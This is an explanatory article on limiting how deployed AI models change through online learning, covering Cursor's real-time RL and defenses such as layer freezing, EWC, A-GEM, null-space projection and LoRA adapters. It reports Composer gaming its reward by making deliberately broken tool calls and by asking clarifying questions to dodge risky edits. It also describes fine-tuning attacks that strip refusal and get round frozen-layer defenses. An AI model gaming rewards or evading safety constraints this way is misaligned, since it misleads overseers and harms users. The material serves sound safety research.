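# Bounded adaptation: limiting what a deployed AI model may change as it learns

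## Learning after deployment and the three ways to limit it

Bounded adaptation is the practice of limiting how an AI model may change while people are using it. Developers train and test most language models before releasing them, and everyone then uses the same version until a successor replaces it. Some systems keep learning from the people and tasks they encounter after release, which is called online learning. This is useful because users constantly supply free corrections. But every update, meaning every change to what the system has learned, can undo behavior that the developer tested before release.

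A developer can restrict which components of a system may change, how much they may change, and how much any one source of feedback can influence them. All three restrictions apply to the system's internals, but people mostly care about its behavior, and it is far from settled how much limiting the internals guarantees about behavior.

### Weights, layers and gradient updates

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last layer of a language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program writes text by drawing tokens according to those probabilities.

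Training changes the weights by gradient updates. A toy network with a single weight, *w* = 2, multiplies its input by that weight, so it returns 6 for the input 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1. The gradient is the slope of that error as *w* changes, here 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6, so raising *w* would increase the error. The update therefore lowers *w* slightly. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94, the output becomes 5.82, and the squared error falls to about 0.67. A real update adjusts many weights at once, averaging over a batch of examples. Nothing in this procedure limits its effect to those examples. The model uses the same weights for every input, so training on Python indentation may slightly change how it answers a question about medicine.

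When a model keeps learning after deployment, the tests run before its release describe an earlier version than the one people use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents that learn on the job, calls this the loss of a last-mover advantage, because safety training and testing used to come last and are now followed by further learning. The essay calls updates unbounded when the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that evaluators examined, and it expresses the hope that companies will not release such agents to the general public. A research talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, makes the related point that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model.

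### What can change in a deployed agent

An agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act, for instance by editing files or running commands. Changes can persist from one day to the next in five parts of such a system. The first is the model's weights, which change through gradient updates. The second is the context window, the text the model reads before it responds, where a long-running agent may keep a record of its past work. The third is memory, which consists of text, records or lookup entries stored outside the main weights. The model reads these when they seem relevant, as with the instruction files that coding agents keep alongside a project. The fourth is the surrounding program, or scaffold, which determines when to call the model and what to do with its answers. An engineer or the agent itself can rewrite it. The fifth is the set of tools, such as search engines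 and compilers. Adding a tool can expand what an agent does without changing the weights.

Some of these parts are far easier to inspect than others. A reviewer can read a text memory, filter it, and delete it if the agent starts behaving badly, but nobody can read a million altered weights that way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favors text for this reason, but with reservations. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in files can easily copy them, and testers will struggle to simulate a memory that holds months of connected experience before release.

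Forecasts differ on how soon agents will learn well from experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought the problem would take more than a few years, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it might be easier than it seems. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, observed that the field still largely treated the problem as one of managing context. But by then at least one company had been changing the weights of a commercial product several times a day.

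### Cursor's Composer

That company is Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI models built in. SpaceX acquired it in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported the product's name change on November 30, but the technical sources use the old name.

Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its actions. In their simplified example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which comes to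 *p* − 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward speaks up only when the chance of acceptance exceeds one in four. The update itself rests on a theorem about policies, a policy being the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions:

gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log π(action | situation) ]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. The formula holds only for actions drawn from the current policy, so after every update Cursor has to release the new model to users to collect new data. Each cycle of training and release took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If usage held steady, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the gain came from making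 fewer suggestions that users would have rejected.

In March 2026 (the date given by Daily Dose of Data Science), Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and distills them into reward signals. It then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and tests the new version for significant regressions, using evaluation suites that include its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint. At that pace, it would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year, and it is hard to imagine any of them getting the weeks of scrutiny that a major release can get.

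The team compared versions of Composer 1.5 by A/B testing, in which different users receive different versions at the same time. Edits that persisted in the user's codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, but I think this omission is minor because Cursor has enough users to detect small effects. The more important limitation is that all three figures measure usefulness, and a model could improve on all three while becoming more likely to write insecure code that nobody notices.

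Composer twice learned to exploit a gap in the reward during training. In one case, the gap involved tool calls, which Composer often needs to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call earns nothing. Training made honest attempts less likely but didn't penalize broken calls, so the probability of a broken call grew. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

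In the other, subtler case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, but they also became a way to avoid risky edits, and nothing in the reward reversed that incentive. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

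Jackson and colleagues argue that online learning is in one respect safer than training in a simulator. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but real users complain, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. This is reasonable when users can see the fault and care about it. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users really want, and harm to a third party, or harm that appears a year later, may never lead to a complaint.

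Newer research proposes updating a model's weights from more kinds of feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. The method compares the model's original response with what the same model would have done had it already seen that message, and trains toward the hindsight version. Training on real conversations from the WildChat collection improved scores on alignment and instruction-following benchmarks without degrading other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop for settings where the environment returns only text, such as error messages. The system draws lessons from deployment, consolidates them into the model and redeploys it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to limit each change to the cases where the feedback applies, which is a difficulty for all such methods. A user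 who writes "too long" may want shorter answers always, or only for this kind of task, and some messages offer no reliable basis for a lasting change.

### Which components, how far, how much per source

The bluntest limit is on which components may change. The developer freezes most of the network's weights, so they cannot change, and confines learning to a chosen part. That part may be a few layers, a memory, or an adapter, which is a small trainable addition to a frozen network. A common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds to it the product *BA* of two thin matrices, and only *B* and *A* are trained. In the smallest case, *B* is a single column, such as (1, 2), and *A* is a single row, such as (0.1, 0.3). Their product is a matrix with rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has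 rank one. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a rank-one adapter for it has 2,000. Even very small adapters, however, can alter a model greatly.

A limit on how far a model may change requires a measure of distance and a fixed point to measure from. The fixed point is normally the reference model, the tested version that later versions have to stay near. One way to enforce the limit is projection, which replaces a proposed set of weights with the nearest set inside an allowed region. Suppose a model has two weights, the reference values are (0, 0), and the rule allows any point within distance 1. If an update proposes (1.2, 1.6), which is at distance 2, projection replaces it with (0.6, 0.8), which is in the same direction from the reference but at distance 1.

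Limits per source restrict how much any one user, account or supplier of data can contribute to an update. If an update averages the contributions of 1,000 users, one user with an enormous gradient can dominate it. If the developer first shrinks every contribution to a length of at most 1, no user adds more than 0.001 to the average. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a reason for such limits. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model can filter the whole dataset before training starts, but an attacker can feed a continually learning agent bad examples one at a time, which makes them much harder to spot. An attacker with a thousand accounts can still get around a cap per user.

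As published, Composer's cycle has none of these limits in strict form. Every weight may change. Large batches dilute each user's influence, but Jackson and colleagues mention no cap on that influence and no maximum distance from a reference model. They do describe a test at the end of each cycle, which can catch changes that no distance measure would flag but can miss ones its designers did not think to look for.

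### From parameters to consequences

A limit on weights is several steps removed from the harm it is meant to prevent. The weights determine the model's outputs on given inputs. Those outputs, together with the inputs users actually provide, determine the rate of harmful outputs. The consequences of harmful outputs then unfold over time and depend on how the world reacts. A parameter bound limits the weights, an output bound limits how much the outputs change on given inputs, and a behavior bound limits how often harmful outputs or outcomes occur in use. Inferring each bound from the previous one requires an argument that can fail.

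The basic tool for bounding how much a change in weights can change outputs is the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone has spectral norm 3, since it turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) and stretches no vector by more. If an update adds a matrix with spectral norm 0.1 to a layer's weight matrix, and the vector entering the layer has length 5, the result of the multiplication moves by at most 0.5. This guarantee covers only one multiplication in one layer, and the model's many later layers may stretch the difference again.

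To compare outputs one needs a distance between probability distributions. Suppose that on a certain request the reference model produces a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and an acceptable one with probability 0.999, and that after an update the figures are 0.01 and 0.99. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.009 + 0.009) / 2 = 0.009. It equals the largest change in the probability of any event. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, with the average taken under the first distribution:

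KL(new ‖ reference) = 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Swapping the two distributions changes the result to about 0.007. A harmless change can score higher. If the model used to choose between two equally good variable names with even odds and now prefers one of them 60 to 40, the KL divergence is about 0.020 and the total variation distance is 0.1. Both measures are therefore larger for a shift in taste than for a tenfold rise in a rare harm. A ratio bound limits how many times likelier any output may become. By that measure the rise in harm is the larger change, at 10 against 1.2, so choosing a measure involves judging which changes matter.

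The rate of harm depends on what users ask for as well as on the model. Suppose a coding model makes a destructive mistake on 5% of database migrations and on one in 100,000 of all other requests. If migrations make up 1% of the traffic, the overall rate is about 0.05%. If a large new customer raises migrations to 10% of the traffic, the rate rises to about 0.5%, even though the model hasn't been updated. An output bound that holds on every input would still limit how much an update could add to these rates, but if a developer has checked the bound only on last month's requests, that may be weak evidence that it will hold on next month's.

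Consequences are even harder to bound, because the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Composer's edits become part of the code it later reads. Programmers who have found it reliable check its work less, and the feedback they then leave goes into the next update. That update may stay within its limit, but the effects of very many such updates add up. The rate of harmful outputs also counts a deleted file once, whether it was a scratch file or a company's only copy of its accounts.

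## Freezing layers and protecting directions in weight space

The most direct way to keep an update from undoing tested behavior is to find the weights that produce the behavior and allow only the others to change. Most research on this idea studies whether safety-trained models keep refusing harmful requests, because refusal is easy to measure. Researchers send a model the same list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Refusal often weakens even when the new data are harmless. These experiments are directly relevant to online learners, which repeat this kind of training every few hours or days. But most of the experiments test only one round of training and only refusal, so they would not detect other failures, such as a coding model deleting a customer's database.

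### Locating refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights that matter to refusal. They gave each weight a score:

importance of *w* = | *w* × gradient of the loss with respect to *w* |

The loss is low when the model gives the refusals in a set of examples. The score estimates how much that loss would change if *w* became zero, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. Wei and colleagues computed the scores on refusals and again on ordinary instructions, and selected the weights that ranked high only on refusals. In Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero, all selected this way, raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0 to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks stayed above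 50%, compared with 58% before.

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the few weights that appear to carry refusal would preserve it while they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. After 10 examples with nothing frozen, the model answered 53% of harmful requests. Freezing the 67% of weights with the highest safety scores cut that to 23%. After 100 examples, the same freezing only cut the rate from 94% to 89%. They suggested that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the frozen weights.

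*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, by Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and two co-authors (2025), freezes whole layers rather than single weights. The method records the vector that each layer produces for various queries and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the early layers, the vectors for a malicious query and an ordinary one are about as similar as those for two ordinary queries. Somewhere in the middle of the network they begin to diverge, which gives a rough band of layers. To locate the edges of the band more precisely, the method scales the weights of the candidate layers and counts how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model now refuses, a tendency called over-rejection. It then moves the edges to where the effect is strongest. During fine-tuning, the method sets the gradient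 for these "safety layers" to zero, so they stay unchanged while all the others learn. This procedure is called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the frozen band runs from layer 6 to layer 12.

SPPFT does preserve some safety. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on three ordinary tasks, it gave unsafe responses to an average of 52% of malicious prompts without SPPFT and 25% with it. But accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 71% without SPPFT to 38% with it. When 5% of the training data for another task was harmful, the unsafe rate was 73% without SPPFT and 41% with it. When half of the data was harmful, the rates were 82% and 65%.

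The location is less certain. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two safety-trained models with counterparts of the same architecture without that training. It traced refusal to the network's middle blocks, which agrees with SPPFT, and to the MLP layers, the parts of each block that process each token's vector separately. But *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied the SPPFT search to four models and could not reproduce the reported bands on any of them.

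### Six models with the located layers frozen

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a defender can rely on the layers shown to matter to refusal. They used six open models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Before the attack, the models refused between 91% and 100% of requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter for each model on 100 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, repeating the attack with three random seeds. Refusal fell to between 0 and 6%.

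To locate the damage, Lee and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the original and attacked models on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the attacked model's internal state with the original's, both during prompt processing and again for every generated token. The attacked model's remaining layers, still damaged, then finished the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, while patching at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. Inserting the original model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost none, so the effect came from information about the request itself. They defined the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which patching restored at least half as much refusal as patching at the last layer. This depth was reproducible in all six models.

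Freezing every layer up to that depth did not stop the attack. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers (0 to 17) and repeated the attack, training only the layers above, and refusal ended at 0 to 1%. The other five models did no better. Freezing so many layers might weaken an attack by leaving fewer parameters to train, so a control run froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network. The table gives ranges over the three seeds. The unsafe rates come from Llama Guard, a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful.

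| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal after attack, located layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, located layers frozen | Unsafe answers, other end frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
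| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing reduced harm, although it did not preserve refusals. The unsafe rate fell on every model, slightly on Llama and greatly on OLMo-2-13B, while freezing the other end of the network mostly had no such effect. Lee and colleagues found that, across the six models, the share of answers that matched no standard refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. When asked to teach people cyberbullying, for example, the attacked Llama model told the user to be kind online. This is a partial success for a developer who cares about harmful content and not about the wording of refusals, but the unsafe rate was still far above the original Llama model's 4% to 5%.

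Neither the adapter nor the choice of band explains the failure. Full fine-tuning of Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen also left refusal at 0 to 1%. Lee and colleagues then tested the bands that SPPFT's inventors had published for four other models. Refusal rates ended between 0 and 19%, and they could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide, higher one on any of the four models. The inventors had evaluated SPPFT on backdoor data and ordinary instructions, so these results are compatible with theirs. A defense can work against accidental erosion and still fail when someone trains the model directly to give harmful answers.

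### Why a located behavior can still be unprotected

A network with two weights shows how patching can succeed where freezing fails. Suppose the network computes *b* × *a* × *x*, with *a* = *b* = 1, and refuses whenever the result exceeds 0.5. A harmful request has *x* = 1, so the result is 1 and the network refuses. An attack that lowers both weights to 0.7 brings the result to 0.49, and the network complies. Patching replaces the first layer's output of 0.7 with the original value of 1. The damaged second layer turns this into 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the network refuses again. Freezing *a* at 1 doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can train again and lower *b* to 0.49, and the network complies as before.

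Patching tests whether a clean first layer is enough to restore refusal after one particular attack has changed the second layer. Freezing the first layer works only if keeping it clean is enough to preserve refusal however later training changes the second. No experiment on a finished attack can establish this much stronger condition.

The damage moved in this way in Llama. The original attack had also changed the layers above 17, but a clean state at layer 15 still restored refusal. When the attacker could train only the upper layers, the transition depth rose from 15 to 27 or 28. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5, well below the original site, the depth stayed at 15. As they froze more of the network, in stages up to layer 27, the total size of the update fell to 55% of the unrestricted attack's, but the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 157%. Similarly, in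 the two-weight network, *b* has to move by 0.51 instead of 0.3 when *a* is frozen.

Freezing nearly every layer limits what users can teach a model and may still not preserve refusal. On four of the six models, training a single layer at the top cut refusal to 13% or less. The two OLMo models were more resistant, and OLMo-2-13B with a single trainable layer still refused 90% to 96% of requests and gave no unsafe answers. Training four layers at the bottom broke refusal on all six models, so freezing a band of middle layers, as SPPFT does, does not protect a model whose bottom four layers can still learn.

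Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from research on editing facts, in which Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is not the best layer at which to change it. Another of Lee and colleagues' results casts doubt on the way SPPFT chooses its layers. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the original model's internal states. When they applied it to the attacked model, it still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time. Models that had never received safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as safety-trained ones. Most of the ability to detect a malicious request therefore comes from general pretraining, and an attack can leave it largely intact while eliminating refusal. The layers where malicious and ordinary queries diverge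 may be where the model detects harm rather than where it determines its response.

### When freezing helps

The same freeze can work well when the model trains on only a few harmful examples. After five, Llama-3.1-8B with layers 0 to 17 frozen still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, as often as the original. It refused 0 to 5% with nothing frozen and 16% to 24% with the other end of the network frozen. The protection survived ten examples but not twenty-five. After twenty-five, OLMo-2-7B still refused 95% to 98%, and Tulu and Qwen kept part of their protection. On Yi, freezing either end worked about equally well after ten examples, so that result gives no reason to prefer the located layers.

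In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the training data for a legitimate task. They trained Llama on 100 examples, 5% of them harmful. With the located layers frozen, the refusal rate was 74% to 92%, compared with 0 to 10% when every layer could learn. The frozen version also learned the task, as its average loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 before training to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 with nothing frozen. At 15% harmful data, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%, and at 35% it was almost gone. A provider can therefore use freezing against accidental contamination, but anyone who controls the mixture can defeat it by adding more harmful examples.

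Every mixture had 100 examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the fraction or the number of harmful examples determines the outcome. This matters for an online learner, because a system that takes in five harmful examples per cycle would reach twenty-five, the number at which Llama's protection had collapsed, after five cycles. The good examples in each cycle might dilute the effect of the harmful ones, or the harm might accumulate even though the fraction stays at 5%. Lee and colleagues trained each model once and did not test a sequence of updates. Their data suggest that a developer who relies on freezing should also limit how many examples one source can contribute, and should measure refusal over many cycles.

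### Making important weights expensive to move

Freezing treats a weight as either fixed or free. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead charges more for moving important weights. It comes from research on continual learning, where the standard problem is that a network trained on a new task forgets an old one. If refusal is the old task, training minimizes

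loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ,safe is its value in the safety-trained reference model, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. It equals the average squared gradient, with respect to that weight, of the log probability the model gives to its answers on the old task. A large *F*ᵢ means small changes in the weight noticeably change those answers.

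Suppose two weights have *F* values of 100 and 1, λ is 1, and the loss on the new data has a constant gradient of 1 for both. Each weight moves until the penalty's slope, *F*ᵢ times the distance moved, balances that gradient, so the first moves 0.01 and the second moves 1. A gradient ten times as large would move both ten times as far, so the method discourages movement without setting a maximum. It also penalizes changes to each weight separately, but two changes that are harmless alone may do damage together.

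Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested elastic weight consolidation on a version of Llama-2-7B that they had trained to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on harmless data for one of three tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on math problems, the model complied with 66% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. Elastic weight consolidation reduced this only to 45%. On a programming task, it reduced compliance from 46% to 9%, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 21% to 9%. Alssum and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing old knowledge against new. The importance scores may also be a bad guide once the weights have changed substantially, because they are measured before fine-tuning.

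### Keeping updates out of protected directions

An update can also change many weights at once in a combination that leaves the protected behavior alone. Average gradient episodic memory, or A-GEM, looks for such combinations by storing a set of safety examples and computing two gradients at each step. One gradient, *g*, comes from the user's data, and the other, *s*, comes from the stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, following *g* would make the model worse on the safety examples, and the method removes the conflicting part:

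new *g* = *g* − (*g* · *s* / ‖*s*‖²) *s*

For instance, let *g* = (3, −1) and *s* = (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the method adds (0, 1) to *g* and obtains (3, 0). The model still learns along the first coordinate, while the second, which safety depends on, does not change. Alssum and colleagues say the method formally guarantees that the loss on the stored examples does not rise. Strictly, this holds only for very small steps, and only for the average loss, so the model can get worse on one stored example if it gets better on another.

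On harmless data, A-GEM kept compliance below 2% on all three tasks. When 10% of the training data was harmful, compliance rose to 17% on the math task and 15% on a task of classifying movie reviews. Methods that compare the model's outputs or internal states directly did better. Dark experience replay was the most reliable. It stores the reference model's numerical outputs on a few hundred safety examples and penalizes any departure from them during training. Compliance stayed between 2% and 6% with 10% harmful data, and was 5% on the math task with 30%. However, the method made the model overcautious. After the math task, it refused 14% of the questions in benchmarks of harmless questions that look harmful, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model refused 1%.

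Null-space projection is stricter than A-GEM, because it tries to leave a layer's output unchanged on every protected input, not just on average. Peng and colleagues apply it as follows. They run the safety-trained model on a set of harmful prompts that it correctly refuses and collect the vectors entering a layer with weight matrix *W*. These vectors form the columns of a matrix *X*. An update Δ*W* leaves the layer's output on all of them unchanged if

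(*W* + Δ*W*)*X* = *WX*, which requires Δ*W* *X* = 0.

To find updates with this property, Peng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of *XX*ᵀ. The refused prompts' vectors have large components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and almost none along eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero. The near-zero eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix *U*, and Π = *UU*ᵀ projects onto the space they span. Replacing each update Δ*W* with Δ*W*Π makes its effect on the collected prompts nearly zero.

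Suppose a layer has two-dimensional inputs and every refused prompt enters it as a multiple of (1, 1). The unused direction is (1, −1), and Π has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the proposed update to one row of *W* is (0.4, 0), projection turns it into (0.2, −0.2). On the input (1, 1), the output then changes by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. On a harmless input such as (1, 0), it changes by 0.2, so the layer can still learn. But on a new kind of harmful prompt that enters as (1, 0.5), the output changes by 0.1, and the method does not limit the effect of that change. More varied protected prompts use more directions, which leaves fewer for learning. In practice, the developer must also choose a cutoff for "near zero", which makes the protection approximate even on the collected prompts.

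### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues argue that a limit on weights needs a companion limit on activations, the vectors passing between layers. If a layer's weights change by Δ*W* and its input changes from *h* to *h* + Δ*h*, the change in the layer's output before its nonlinear function is approximately

*W*Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*

A constraint on this layer's weights limits only the part of the output change that comes from Δ*W*. If the input has shifted, the unchanged weights pass the shift along and may amplify it. Conversely, if activations are held steady on a set of reference prompts, weight changes can still alter the output on other prompts.

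On a fixed prompt, the activations entering a layer can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. If every matrix that can learn satisfied Δ*W* *X* = 0 exactly, the first layer's output on the protected prompts would stay the same, and therefore so would the output of every later layer. The limit on activations is still useful because real projections are approximate, they may not cover every matrix, and small errors can grow from layer to layer.

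Peng and colleagues' combined method, CWAC, uses a sparse autoencoder to decide which activations to hold steady. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a dense activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. From these, they select features associated with refusal. Each training step includes a batch of harmful prompts, with a penalty equal to the squared change in the selected features since before fine-tuning. CWAC also applies the null-space projection to gradient updates to the weights.

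CWAC cut Llama-2-7B-chat's average unsafe rate to 11% in the same experiments where SPPFT cut it from 52% to 25%, and its task accuracy matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. Each half of the method worked fairly well alone, and the combination worked best on all four models tested. The unsafe rate still rose with the share of harmful data, from 10.5% with 5% harmful data to 31% with 50% in the movie-review task. Mixing harmful examples into a dataset is also a milder test than the one Lee and colleagues used, in which attackers knew which defense they faced. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the tests mainly covered explicit harmful requests.

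### How separate safety is from everything else

All these methods would be much easier if a model had directions that served only refusal, because a developer could then block movement along them without impairing learning. The title of a 2025 case study by Kaustubh Ponkshe and colleagues, *Safety subspaces are not linearly distinct*, contradicts the idea that such directions exist, and Peng and colleagues cite the study as a reason not to rely only on limits on weights.

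Wei and colleagues found directions in Llama-2-7B-chat whose removal damages refusal and little else. Each of the model's weight matrices decomposes into up to 4,096 rank-one pieces. Removing only the piece most important to refusal cut benchmark accuracy from 58% to 38%, so that piece also supported other abilities. But when they first subtracted whatever the refusal-related pieces shared with ordinary abilities, removing a few of them brought compliance with plainly worded harmful requests to 71% and left accuracy at 58%. As with the frozen layers, though, showing that a change in one place breaks a behavior does not show that holding that place fixed will preserve it.

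Li and colleagues tested whether different data lead to the same protected region. They applied four published methods, each with ten sets of harmful prompts, and measured overlap as the number of components common to all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. Three of the methods produced regions, and the score for most models fell between 0.28 and 0.72. Scores dropped further when they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, for example from 0.29 to 0.18 for one method on Llama-2-7B-chat with regions containing 1% of the weights.

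Li and colleagues' low overlap scores are consistent with a sizable stable core. With ten sets, the score can be as low as 0.29 even if 80% of each region is common to all ten, because the remaining 20% can differ every time and add to the total. Random regions of that size would score almost zero. The part that changes with the data is still a problem for a defender, because a region found using last year's harmful prompts may leave out weights that matter for next year's.

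Lee and colleagues tried to repair models after an attack by removing directions from the update, Δ*W*. Like any matrix, Δ*W* is a sum of rank-one pieces that can be ordered by size. After short attacks that changed only the attention weights, which combine information across tokens, removing the two largest pieces restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models. The repair was fragile on Llama-3.1-8B. When the attack changed more kinds of weights and trained for eight passes over the data instead of three, the repaired model refused only about a third as often as the original. When the attacker spread the update evenly over many directions, the repaired model did not refuse at all.

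Lee and colleagues also tried projecting the update onto directions associated with the model's original safety training, in the style of a published defense called Safe LoRA. This restored refusal to between 94% and 98% against the spread-out attack. Shrinking each matrix's update to the size it would have had after projection, without changing its direction, worked just as well.

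## Confining learning to an adapter

A bad update is easiest to undo if the developer never mixed it into the original weights. A LoRA adapter keeps the two apart, because each adapted layer computes

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

with *W* frozen. However long the adapter trains, the base weights stay identical bit for bit, and a developer can confirm this by comparing a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) from before and after. This guarantee covers the base alone, whereas the model that users talk to is the base plus the adapter.

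### Removal and isolation

If the developer switches the adapter off, only the reference model remains, exactly as testers examined it. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a small model to reason, and they note that an operator can toggle the reasoning behavior without storing a second full model. The same switch could serve as an emergency stop for a model that learns online. Removing the adapter discards useful lessons along with harmful ones, so a developer would normally keep older versions and go back only as far as necessary. Removal also can't undo what the model did while the adapter was active, such as writing code or leaving notes in a memory file.

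Adapters can also keep each user's training separate. A server can hold one copy of the base model and attach a different adapter to each request. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) use this method to score several candidate versions of a model, each with its own adapter. If a customer's feedback trains only that customer's adapter, a malicious customer cannot change the weights used for anyone else. This protection depends on ordinary software sending each person's feedback to the right adapter and loading the right adapter for each request. Separate adapters also prevent users from benefiting from one another's corrections, and they do not protect third parties if a customer deliberately trains a private adapter to be harmful.

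### What merging destroys

Developers often merge an adapter, which means computing *W* + *BA* once and storing the result as the new weight matrix. This saves the extra multiplication at run time. Everyone who uses the merged copy shares the change, and the developer can restore the original only from a saved copy of *W*.

Subtracting *BA* again may not restore the original weights, because of rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2, and multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds to 1, so merging loses the change. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996 instead of the original 1. Rounding can also make a merged model give slightly different probabilities from the same model with its adapter kept separate. In *Learning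 to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated text with merged weights but trained with separate ones, so they had to correct for the mismatch, which turned out to be negligible.

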